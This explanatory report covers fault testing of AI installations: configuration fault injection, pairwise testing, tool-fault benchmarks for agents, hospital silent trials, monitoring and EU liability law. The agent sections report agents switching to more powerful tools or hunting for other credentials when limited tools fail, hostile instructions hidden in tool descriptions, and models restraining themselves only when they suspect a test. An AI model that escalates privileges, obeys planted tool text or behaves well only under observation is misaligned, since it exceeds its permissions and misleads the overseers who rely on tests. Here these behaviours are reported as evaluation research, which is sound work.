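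*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites the finding by Yin and colleagues that configuration problems made up 27% of customer support cases at a major storage company. This figure only approximates the share of failures, because customers don't report problems they fix themselves or never notice.

*ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) describes a tool that automatically adds the kinds of mistakes people make, such as leaving out a line or hitting a neighbouring key, to a working configuration file. It then starts the software and runs a few simple tests. The software may fail to start, start but fail a test, or pass every test. MySQL passed every test despite the mistake in 17% of 327 cases, Postgres in 22% of 98 and Apache in 57% of 120. These percentages are not silent failure rates, because some of the mistakes were harmless. For example,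 Postgres and Apache ignore capitalisation in the names of settings.

Two typing errors show how much the software's design matters. MySQL accepted "1M0", probably a slip for "10M", and stopped reading at the M. When Postgres received 15600 instead of 153600, it shut down with a message that the number had to be at least 16 times another setting.

Xu and colleagues went further by extracting the rules from the source code. If a program checks that a value lies between 4 and 255, for example, their tool SPEX records that range as a constraint. A companion tool breaks each constraint, starts the software and runs the software's own tests. It reports a problem unless the software identifies the wrong setting. From seven systems, they extracted about 3,800 constraints and found 743 bad reactions:

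| Reaction to a wrong setting | Number |
|---|---|
| Changed the setting without telling the user | 378 |
| Ignored the setting without telling the user | 221 |
| Failed a test without identifying the setting | 83 |
| Stopped without identifying the setting | 35 |
| Crashed or hung | 26 |

The software silently changed or ignored the setting in 599 (81%) of the 743 cases where it reacted badly to an injected fault. The commercial storage system read a file size of "9G" as 9 bytes, and Squid, a web proxy, treated the value "yes" as "off".

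Developers confirmed or fixed 364 of the problems, all of which could be fixed with 97 code patches. Some developers rejected the reports. OpenLDAP, a directory server, crashed if an administrator asked for more than 16 listener threads, a limit the manual didn't mention. Its developer refused to change either the program or the manual because the setting was invalid.

Some faults, like the one on Knight Capital's eighth server, do no harm until something triggers them. At one large storage company, such latent errors caused 75% of the high-severity configuration problems, according to *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage* (2016). The test tasks therefore need to include rare operations, such as restoring a backup, switching to a spare server or returning to an idle session.

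### Covering ten settings with six installations

Tests that break one assumption at a time miss faults that occur only when two are broken together. Yin and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of parameter mistakes were inconsistencies between settings, and OWASP's *Periodic Table of Vulnerabilities Application Misconfiguration* warns that settings can be safe individually but unsafe in combination. Kimi K2's tool calls failed in this way because vLLM's security filter was incompatible with Moonshot's code.

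Ten on/off settings allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 installations. Testing them all in sequence would take about 640 days with a test suite as long as the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which takes about 15 hours to run.

*Pairwise testing* covers every combination of values for every two settings. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has four combinations (both off, both on, and one on with the other off in either order), for a total of 180. One installation covers 45 of them at once, one for each pair. Six installations can cover all 180, which takes less than four days. In this table, 1 means on and 0 means off:

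| Installation | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is off in installation 1 and on in three of the other five, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings, such as A and J, are therefore both off in installation 1. They are also both on in at least one installation (here, installation 4), because two groups of three chosen from five must overlap. Because the groups differ, each setting is also on in some installation where the other is off. There are ten ways to choose three installations from five, so the method works for up to ten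 settings.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings combine. Three on/off settings have eight combinations, so six installations miss at least two. In the table, A, B and J are never all on together. Grigorev lost his database because the agent could write files, its credential could delete databases and nothing protected the database from deletion. If A, B and J stood for those conditions, all six installations could have passed. With ten on/off settings, twelve well-chosen installations are enough to cover every combination of any three.

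The method also covers only the settings and values that someone listed. If an alert threshold is listed only as on or off, the tests can't show that it works at 14 but not at 37. When an installation fails, the tester still has to change one setting at a time to find the cause. If a single wrong setting stops the system from starting, the tester learns nothing from that installation about the 36 pairs among the other nine settings. Because a language model's answers vary, the tester has to run each installation many times.

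### Agents with broken tools

Recent benchmarks apply fault injection to agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. In each run with a fault, one tool call went wrong once: the call timed out, the tool disappeared, a parameter had a new name, or the tool returned a plausible but wrong value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value.

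Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked, so some of their reports in the 58.8% of wrong-value runs were probably right by chance. If agents raise unfounded complaints equally often when a value is wrong, they actually noticed about 44% of the wrong values: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness with a different study design. Their software, AgentCheck, records a run with working tools, then replays it with one tool's response changed. Five agent configurations each faced 120 scenarios and passed between 77 and 105 of them. On average, they passed 92% of scenarios with tool errors or changed interfaces and 92% of those with security faults, but only 48% of those with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, three of the five gave India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although the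 tool's response included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the data scenarios themselves but adapted many of the others from existing benchmarks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Neither study included today's strongest models.

The obvious remedies help mainly with faults that produce errors. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but no remedy they tried raised its score on outdated data above 4, since a second request to an outdated index returns the same outdated page. When Kraishan told two versions of one model to check every result, they noticed about as many wrong values as before (59.6%, compared with 60.6%). Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

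A larger model may not make agents more resistant to tool faults either. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) connected agents to their tools through a program that could delay, corrupt or block responses. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, for 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the data can't rule out a modest advantage.

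About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so even a perfect agent could not have finished some of the tasks. An agent that honestly reported the broken tool might also have scored badly. The drop in the score therefore does not measure how often agents failed silently.

A poorly chosen measure can hide silent failures. The agents in that study still completed 93% of the runs with faults, so counting completed runs would have shown little change. Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated environment with the state after a normal run. The two matched in 60.4% of runs with a wrong value, close to the 63.3% rate at which two normal runs matched each other. This comparison misses an agent that reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user, because the account does not change. A test therefore also has to check what the agent tells the user.

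Most of these tests inject one fault per run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead describes a benchmark that gives every eligible tool step the same chance of a fault. At 10% per step, a task with ten such steps has a 65% chance of at least one fault. Random injection is more realistic for long tasks, but makes it harder to tell which fault caused a failure.

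Broken tools also lead agents to use more powerful tools than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a choice of three limited tools and three more powerful ones in each of 544 scenarios. Every tool could do the job, but the limited ones returned temporary errors. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried limited one was still available.

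GPT-5.2 chose the powerful tool in 53 scenarios, or about 10%, but it tried a limited one first in all but five of them. A test with working tools would probably have put its rate at about 1%. The PocketOS agent similarly went looking for another token after it met a credential mismatch. *FORTIS* (2026) reports that models also overreach when nothing is broken, by switching to a stronger tool when a limited one lacks an optional feature.

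Anthropic also tests its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a program) to see whether the models use credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

There is less evidence about misleading tool descriptions. Mazumder and Lia cite MCPTox, a benchmark in which hostile instructions hidden in tool descriptions worked 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent. In AgentCheck's own scenarios with misleading descriptions, the five configurations resisted in 46 of 50 cases. The figures aren't comparable, since one describes the worst agent and the other averages five configurations. Both also concern attacks, whereas an integrator's honest mistake, such as connecting a tool labelled "clean up test data" to the live database, contains no suspicious instruction for the agent to notice.

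### Unforeseen sites and suspicious models

A developer can't foresee every site, but many faults don't depend on the site. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect tools to agents. They sorted the failures into six types, all of which a developer can inject without knowing the customer. About 71% of the faults in the mix were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing responses.

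Silent faults are probably more common than that, because people report only the problems they notice. Even at 19%, they would account for slightly more than half of the faults agents missed if, as Kraishan's results suggest, agents missed 41% of the faults with bad content and 9% of the others.

The objection still holds for many other errors. Xu and colleagues estimated that their tools could have prevented 24% to 38% of the past configuration mistakes they examined in four systems. In many of the remaining cases, the user had chosen a valid setting that didn't do what they wanted, or the fault lay in how two programs worked together. Testing is harder with AI because SPEX could extract its rules from source code, but most of a learned model's assumptions about its data were never written down.

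A developer can give its tests to integrators, as Moonshot does with the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Each integrator can then add its own units, documents and permissions to them. Some faults will still appear only with live data at the site.

Another objection is that a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Parsers and search indexes would still work as they do in normal use, and a mail server would still refuse a deletion from a read-only credential. The model also couldn't guess that the shop changed its returns policy last week. But it may check its work more carefully, which would make the silent failure rate look too low.

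An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters most in tests of restraint, such as whether the agent uses a credential it happens to find. If it leaves the credential alone only because of that suspicion, the measured rate of misuse will be too low.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise. AgentCheck replays a recorded run and changes only one response, and Kraishan's instructions to the agents didn't mention an experiment. The software from Iannillo and colleagues marks each injected response with a header so that testers can tell artificial faults from real ones in the logs. An integrator who uses it should keep the header out of the model's input.

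Testers can also separate the runs in which a model mentions a test from the rest. Suppose an agent misuses a credential in 3 of the 300 runs where it mentions a test and in 8 of the 100 where it doesn't. The overall rate is 2.75%, but 8% is probably a better guide to normal use. Even that may be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The integrator should therefore limit the agent's credentials even if the agent passes every test of restraint.

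## Testing at the site and after launch

Tests before release can include a wrong unit or a missing document, but they can't show whether a particular hospital has made either mistake. Someone has to test the finished installation with the site's own connections, patients and staff, and only the deployer can do this or allow someone else to. Most of the published evidence on these tests comes from hospitals.

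### Known-answer cases

The quickest check is to send a few cases whose correct results are known through the system. Suppose the hospital with the glucose model creates a test patient in its laboratory system, with a reading of 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL). The risk on the ward's screen should be 50%. If it is 0.3%, somebody has left out the unit conversion. A second test patient with no reading would show whether the software turns an empty field into a zero.

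The test case has to enter the system at the same point as real data. If the integrator types 200 directly into the model, the model will give the right answer, but the faulty connection will go untested. With QRISK2, only a test patient with a coded record could have exposed TPP's mapping errors.

American hospitals already use this method on software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* describes the test, which the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation, includes in its annual survey. The test uses test patients and medication orders to check which orders set off a warning in the hospital's own system. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* recommends a similar test, at least once a year, for new AI tools that help doctors order medication. It cites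 evidence that hospitals that had taken the Leapfrog test several times did better than those taking it for the first time, although more careful hospitals may also be more likely to keep taking it.

The same cases are useful again after every update. *EASE* describes software that measures brain tumours on scans, and a set of 20 reference scans to rerun whenever the software changes. If the tumour outlines stay the same, the update can go live. If they change, an expert has to check them again, and a difference of more than 25% in any accepted tumour's volume counts as substantial.

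*Artificial intelligence in medicine* argues that manufacturers should supply reference data, expected results and tolerance limits. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues advise each site to keep its own benchmark cases. A hospital needs both, because the manufacturer's scans don't come from the hospital's scanner.

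Data feeds can have their own simple checks. *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* recommends that a program stop with an error when it finds an unknown column heading, instead of dropping the column. It also recommends comparing the number of rows before and after processing, which caught two bugs during development.

### Silent trials

Known-answer cases find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data while nobody acts on its output, so the trial also includes cases that nobody expected.

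Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran a silent trial from August to December 2020. The model read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which children would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. It flagged all 523 kidneys, although 387 had no obstruction. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, so checking sensitivity alone would not have revealed the failure.

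Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how they looked for the cause. The new patients were younger, and their obstructions were more often on the right. But when they gave the model each child's age and which side the affected kidney was on, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main problem was that the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85.

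The format didn't explain everything, because the model still cleared only 32% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 69% on the stored images. After retraining on both sets of images, it reached an AUROC of 0.91 and cleared 54% in a second silent trial.

A known-answer test on images of five unobstructed kidneys could have found the format problem sooner. A working installation would have wrongly flagged about 31% of unobstructed kidneys, so it would have flagged all five only about 0.3% of the time (0.31⁵). The test would have worked only if the tester had exported the images in the clinic's current format.

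Most drops in performance are smaller. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports a silent trial at Stanford of twelve models that predict whether a laboratory test will be abnormal. All twelve had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live data than on stored data. The stored data had gone through several conversions that the live data had not, so faulty mapping may explain some of the difference. Patients and medical practice may also have changed, since the stored records dated from 2015 to 2021 and the trial took place in early 2023.

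Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found a way to separate these two explanations. They ran a model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection silently at the University of Michigan for a year. Afterwards, they extracted the same year's data again from the research database and ran the model on that version. The patients and dates were identical, so any difference had to come from the way the data reached the model:

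total gap = (old stored data − new stored data) + (new stored data − live data)

With their AUROCs, this is (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011. The AUROC did not fall over time, so the live connection accounted for the whole loss. The loss was small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison revealed specific faults. The live system had failed to run on 10 of 356 days. Replacing the live version of patients' past medications with the stored version raised the AUROC by 0.018 in the first half of the trial.

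A silent trial can also reveal changes that no developer could have predicted. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto tested CHARTwatch, which warns staff that a patient may die or need intensive care. During the trial, the hospital switched to a new blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the team had to rescale the results. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the team stopped using nurses' notes and medication data because the database connections were unreliable. Removing these data did not reduce the model's accuracy.

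Nobody seems to know how many hospitals run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a global review that found no clear guidelines for these trials and huge variation in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for evidence on clinical AI after development and included only 18 studies. They left out unpublished hospital reports, so hospitals probably do more testing than the literature suggests.

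### How many cases are enough?

A trial has to run long enough to meet a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent inputs all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Share of inputs affected | Cases needed | Working days at 20 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
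| 10% | 29 | 2 |
| 5% | 59 | 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |

If n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 cases with no errors, the true rate could still be 1%.

The formula assumes that someone recognises every error. If reviewers notice only half of them, testing for a fault that affects 1% of inputs requires 598 cases. The formula also assumes that the cases are a fair sample, but 300 images from one scanner don't test how the system performs on another.

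A small clinic can check its connections this way, but it will struggle to measure accuracy. Suppose 1% of its patients have the disease. In 15 days it sees 300 patients, of whom about three are sick. If the system catches all three, it could still miss up to 63% of cases in the long run (3/n is too rough for such a small number). To show that the system misses fewer than 10%, the clinic would need to see it catch 29 sick patients in a row. That would take about 2,900 patients, or 145 working days.

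Even large hospitals have this difficulty with rare conditions. Michigan's trial covered 26,864 hospital stays but only 188 infections. A six-month silent run in the heart services of Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital, covered 1,052 admissions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. At Michigan's infection rate, that would include about seven cases. (The London model predicted length of stay, which every patient has, so it did not face this problem.)

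A small clinic should test its own connections and get most of its evidence on accuracy from larger sources. It could pool results with other clinics that use the same product, as long as somebody also checks each clinic's results separately. Otherwise, a good average could hide one clinic with the wrong units.

### Local validation, once or repeatedly

Local validation measures how accurate a system is for a site's own patients. It can use old records or the results of a silent trial. It shows when a threshold doesn't suit the site or when the site's patients differ from the developer's. St. Michael's chose CHARTwatch's threshold to give a PPV of 40% on earlier records from its own wards. The PPV was 31% in the silent trial and 27% in use. Doctors had recommended two false alerts for each correct one, but at 27% there were almost three.

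Medical researchers have traditionally relied on external validation, which tests a model on data from a population other than the one it learned from. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that a good external result is evidence about only one population, in one place, at one time. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests, and that differs between hospitals with similar patients. The paper proposes testing a model at each site before deployment and regularly afterwards, and cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning.

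Youssef and colleagues argue against relying on results from a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and procedures. The Toronto kidney model supports their argument, since a change of file format was enough to ruin it within a single hospital.

But they go too far in suggesting that external validation may be unnecessary. A clinic that sees three sick patients in a trial can't discover that a model misses a third of cases, but a large external study can do so before a thousand clinics install the model. The local test then has to establish whether the clinic's installation works like the one in the study.

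Many hospitals skip the local test. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports a study, based on 2023 data, in which 61% of US hospitals using predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals were less likely to check models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models that predict risks for inpatients. The figures don't show how thorough the checks were or whether anyone repeated them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for checks after deployment.

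### Gradual rollout

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to alerts, because they never see them. A gradual rollout tests this on a small part of the site first. St. Michael's began with two of its seven medical teams in August 2020 and added the other five, the nurses and the palliative care team over six weeks. The hospital measured whether staff checked patients' vital signs as often as the procedure required after an alert. Average weekly compliance was 65% in the first months and 74% by early 2022.

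Starting small limits the harm from a fault, but it also means the fault takes longer to find. CHARTwatch later sent an average of 2.6 alerts a day across all seven teams, so two teams would receive about ten in two weeks. A fault would have to affect at least 26% of alerts for the hospital to have a 95% chance of seeing it among those ten. Some problems will appear only much later. In March 2022, after staff reported that a few patients were setting off a very large number of alerts, the hospital began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth.

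### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

The obvious check after launch, comparing predictions with patient outcomes, can be unreliable. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that outcomes often arrive late or not at all, and that the AI's advice can change them. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with alerts would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this in half of them. Only 20 deteriorate, so the PPV appears to be 20% even though 40% of the alerts were right.

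Stanford's software can randomly vary which patients' results staff see, so the hospital can correct for this effect. Some patients would then not get an alert that might have helped them. Another approach uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's results. This is faster than waiting for outcomes, but the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

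Other signals are available the same day:

| Signal | What a sudden change may mean |
|---|---|
| Average of an input | A new unit, machine or laboratory test |
| Share of empty fields | A broken connection or a renamed field |
| Number of predictions | The software has stopped running for some patients |
| Alerts per 100 patients | A changed threshold, a faulty input or sicker patients |
| Share of alerts that staff override | More false alarms, or staff who have stopped reading them |

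If a hospital's average glucose is 120 mg/dL and the model suddenly starts receiving an average of 6.7, staff can tell that the units have changed without waiting for patient outcomes.

Alert counts need a more careful rule because they vary by chance. CHARTwatch's daily count had a mean of 2.60 and a standard deviation of 1.71, and there were no alerts on 56 of 584 days (9.6%). A team that investigated every day without alerts would have investigated 56 times. If the team investigated only after three such days in a row, it would still detect a complete stop within three days. If the days are independent, the chance that any three given days all have no alerts is 0.096³, or about 0.09%, so the team would have a false alarm roughly once in three years.

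A fault that removes half the alerts takes longer to detect. Over 28 days, the hospital should expect 28 × 2.60 = 72.8 alerts, with a standard deviation of 1.71 × √28 = 9.0. Limits three standard deviations from the mean would be about 46 and 100. If half the alerts disappeared, the total would average 36 and fall below 46 about nine times in ten. The same rule would usually miss the fault if applied to single weeks, because the lower limit would be just under 5 and a week with half the usual alerts would average 9. The limits also have to allow for winter illness and the number of patients on the ward.

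These rules would miss a fault that raises some scores and lowers others, as the QRISK2 errors did. Running the known-answer cases every night would help catch such faults. Watching every input separately isn't practical for large models. If each of the 8,070 inputs to Michigan's infection model had a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each day, which is typical of limits set at three standard deviations, staff would get about 22 false alarms a day.

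Someone also has to respond to an alarm, and no one responded to Knight Capital's 97 emails. At St. Michael's, the software emails the project team whenever a program fails. If new data don't arrive, it can use an extract up to three hours old. The team has messages ready to tell doctors and nurses when the system is down.

### What incident reports leave out

Deployers could also learn from failures at other sites, but public records rarely contain enough detail. The 943 FDA reports collected by Babic and colleagues all omitted where the event happened. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Some manufacturers asked users for more information but got no reply.

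The categories are also too broad to identify a bad installation. Two of the reports concerned a remote patient monitoring system that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A software bug, a network failure or an old phone number could each cause that, and "malfunction" would describe all three. Ren and colleagues used a coding scheme with 27 main types of device problem, only one of which covers software, including AI.

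Many faults never lead to a report. Manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The system is badly wrong about the group, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% risk still has a 20% chance of being healthy. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it rather than report it. The visible breakdowns that dominated the Macquarie team's events are much easier to report.

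Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes in the conditions in which people use their devices. That would help explain a decline across many sites, but an investigator also needs to know how the particular site had set up the system. For the glucose model, a useful report might include:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 2.1; connection software updated on March 3 |
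| Settings | Expects mg/dL; alerts above a 20% risk |
| Data source | Hospital laboratory feed, which sends mmol/L |
| Permissions | Can read laboratory results; can't order treatment |

A reader who had the number the model received (11.1) and the risk it returned (0.3%) could find the mistake in a minute. For an agent, the permissions would often matter most. A report on the PocketOS deletion would need to include the token's permissions, because they are the reason one request could delete the database.

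Staff shouldn't have to reconstruct all this from memory. Stanford's software already saves each prediction with the time, inputs and patient's identifier. A hospital with such a log could fill in much of a report automatically, after removing the identifiers. The hospital would also need to record the settings and permissions at the time of each prediction, because somebody may change them before an investigation begins.

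## What the law requires of developers and deployers

Whether anyone is legally responsible for a mistake in installing an AI system depends on regulation and liability law. Regulation sets duties in advance, and an authority can enforce them even if nobody has been hurt. Liability law determines who must compensate an injured person. The European Union has recently rewritten both to deal with AI. The United States relies mostly on liability rules that its courts developed for machines and chemicals, plus a few state laws about AI.

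### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places most of its duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes certain uses in employment and policing and, as Osborne Clarke notes, the triage of emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a safety law in Annex I and needs approval from an outside assessor. Many medical devices are in this group.

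The Act divides duties between a *provider* and a *deployer*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, and a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. The provider is usually the developer. The Act has no separate role for an integrator, such as a contractor hired by a hospital to connect a system to its records. The contractor is normally neither provider nor deployer, so the hospital answers to the regulator for the contractor's work and has to rely on their contract to recover any losses.

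The provider must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists their minimum contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and risks from foreseeable misuse. In effect, the provider must write down many of its assumptions about how the system will be used. But Article 13 requires specifications for the input data only "when appropriate", and a provider could decide that a field name is enough.

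The deployer's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Together, the two articles cover most of the mistakes an installer can make:

| Problem | Provider's instructions must cover | Deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or field | Input data, "when appropriate" | Follow the instructions and check that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Threshold that doesn't suit the site | Accuracy, and what could change it | Monitor the system in operation |
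| Staff who can't judge an alert | Measures for human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Fault after an update | Maintenance and software updates | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

Article 26 requires input data to be "relevant and sufficiently representative" but doesn't mention accuracy. A glucose reading in the wrong unit is arguably relevant and representative, so a regulator would have a stronger case if the instructions specified the unit and the hospital ignored them.

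The duty to suspend use of a system has a similar gap. A deployer must stop using a system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. A hospital that discovers a wrong connection has not been following the instructions, so this duty doesn't literally apply. The hospital still has to correct the connection to comply with the instructions, and it must immediately report any serious incident it identifies.

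### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can also take on the provider's much heavier duties, such as assessing whether the system conforms to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

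Ordinary configuration shouldn't count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If a provider had planned for each hospital to retrain a sepsis model on local data, as Epic now recommends in the United States, a hospital that did so would normally remain a deployer. A hospital that instructed a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients would become a provider, because it would have given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

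The original provider must then help the new one. Since the Act was amended in July 2026, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and a hospital that ignores that sentence will have to prove compliance without the developer's records.

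### The new dates

The duties in Articles 13, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

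A triage system could seem to belong in both groups. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines would put it under Annex I, with the later date, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessor. That covers roughly Class IIa and above in the EU's device classification. The EU's medical device rules already apply to such products. A separate December 2025 proposal would move most of the AI requirements for devices into those rules, so the division of duties could change again.

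If a developer puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a triage system in July 2028 and use it for years without any duties under Article 26, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Connecting the system to the wrong field would not trigger those duties, because it doesn't change the design.

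### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation, but the patient can claim it under national negligence law or product liability law. Product liability is strict, meaning the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It explicitly counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, although Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an earlier product under the new ones.

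A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several of the things a court must consider bear directly on installation:

- the instructions for assembly, installation, use and maintenance
- reasonably foreseeable use
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so

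If the refrigerator alarm's manual doesn't explain where to put the sensor, a court can count that against the manufacturer, along with the alarm's failure to protect the vaccines. But the clinic couldn't claim the price of the vaccines under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes and compensates only natural persons. A child who became ill after receiving a spoiled vaccine could claim. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or invasions of privacy, so most of the shoppers whom Rite Aid's system wrongly matched would have no claim under a law like this one.

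### Components, modifications and other people's mistakes

AI products often contain another company's model. Suppose a company builds a medication assistant on a licensed model and uses the wrong chat template, and the assistant gives a patient a dangerous dose. The company is liable as the assistant's manufacturer. Because the company integrated the model into the assistant, the model's developer is also liable if the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. The developer can escape liability by proving that the assistant's defect was due to the assistant's design or to instructions the company gave the developer. This defence should work if the company ignored correct documentation about the template, but probably not if the documentation was wrong.

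The component maker's defence protects a company whose model went into somebody else's product, but not the manufacturer of a finished system that a hospital simply installs. That manufacturer would more likely argue that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This argument fails if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, including a connection that its own engineers made or that it authorised somebody else to make.

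Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't set their own test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Choosing the wrong database field is hard to fit into this definition, because any competent risk assessment should foresee that a customer will connect the system to a database.

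A manufacturer's liability to the victim also doesn't shrink because a third party helped cause the damage. If a defective system and a careless installer together injure a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover part of it from the installer under national law. No contract between the companies can limit what the patient receives.

Some rules help the claimant prove the case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, a patient could argue that a product with missing input specifications breaks such a rule. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

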